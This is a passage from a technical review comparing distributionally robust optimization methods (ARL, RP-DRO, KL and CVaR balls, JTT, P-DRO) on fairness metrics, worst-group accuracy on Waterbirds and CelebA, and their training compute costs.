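*Fairness Under Demographic Scarce Regime* (2023) compared ARL, DRO and CVaR with its own method for data in which few people have recorded demographics. It reports that ARL can improve *equal opportunity*, which requires that people who deserve a positive prediction get one equally often in every group. ARL did not improve *demographic parity*, which requires that every group get positive predictions at the same rate.

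ARL optimizes neither measure, so the result is more a warning about its use than a failure of the method. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another actually earn over $50,000. A perfect classifier gives both groups the highest possible accuracy but misses demographic parity by 20 points. Conversely, Lahoti and colleagues tried a method that penalizes differences in false-positive rates between groups. It narrowed those differences, but on Adult it lowered the worst group's AUC to 0.835, below ERM's. A worst-case method therefore can't be relied on to meet a legal duty to equalize rates.

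For images, the most useful outside reference is *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, which tests a learned adversary and several rival methods on the same two datasets, though not RP-DRO itself. The shares below use each paper's own ERM and oracle scores.

| | Subgroup labels for selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL ball (2022 paper) | No | 23% | 6% |
| RP-DRO | No | 30% | 32% |
| CVaR ball | Yes | 22% | 43% |
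| Class balancing | Yes | 74% | 81% |
| JTT (two rounds of ordinary training) | Yes | 78% | 83% |
| Linear adversary with information limit | Yes | 77% | 81% |

Using labels for selection could account for much of the difference between RP-DRO and the last three rows, since it changed the scores on FDCL18 so much. It can't be the only factor, because the CVaR ball was also selected with labels and closed little of the gap on Waterbirds. When the methods were selected the same way, the learned adversary did no better than class balancing or JTT, so someone with a new image problem and a labelled validation set should try class balancing first.

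Absolute scores from different papers are even harder to compare. ERM gets 60.0%, 68.3% or 71.0% on Waterbirds, depending on who trained it. The optimal-transport reweighting method reached 89.3% there without group labels, which is higher than the oracle's score in Michel and colleagues' experiments, but it relied on a balanced validation set. A fair comparison with RP-DRO would train both methods from the same starting network and select both on validation data with the same skew as the training data.

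### What the second network costs

Michel and colleagues give no timings for RP-DRO's second network, so the figures here are estimates. When the adversary copies the learner's architecture, each step runs and updates two networks of equal size, which takes about twice the computation of an ERM step. The KL ball adds only a quick search for the temperature, using losses the learner has already computed. A search over four settings with five runs each would therefore take about as much computation as 40 ERM runs for RP-DRO and 20 for the KL ball. On FDCL18 the researchers paired a BERT learner with a DistilBERT adversary, which has half as many layers, so each step takes about 1.5 times the computation of an ERM step.

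P-DRO takes more computation. Its adversary scores about 30,000 possible tokens at each position, so a 20-token review requires some 600,000 outputs, while the sentiment classifier needs two. The language model also has to be trained first, and ten passes over WikiText-103 cover about a billion words. Training the classifier on FDCL18 for 20 epochs covers perhaps 60 million, if a tweet has 30 words. The general pretraining can be reused for other datasets, but the model still has to be fitted to each new one.

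ARL's linear adversary adds almost no computation to training. On Adult it has on the order of a hundred parameters, while the learner has more than 8,000. None of these adversaries adds any computation after training, since only the learner is deployed.

For larger learners, Michel and colleagues suggest running the two networks in parallel, which saves time but no computation, or letting them share parameters. The adversary in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* shares the learner's parameters because it is a small network on top of the learner's last layer, and it adds very little computation to each step. When labels are reliable, this is a good way to avoid running a second full network.
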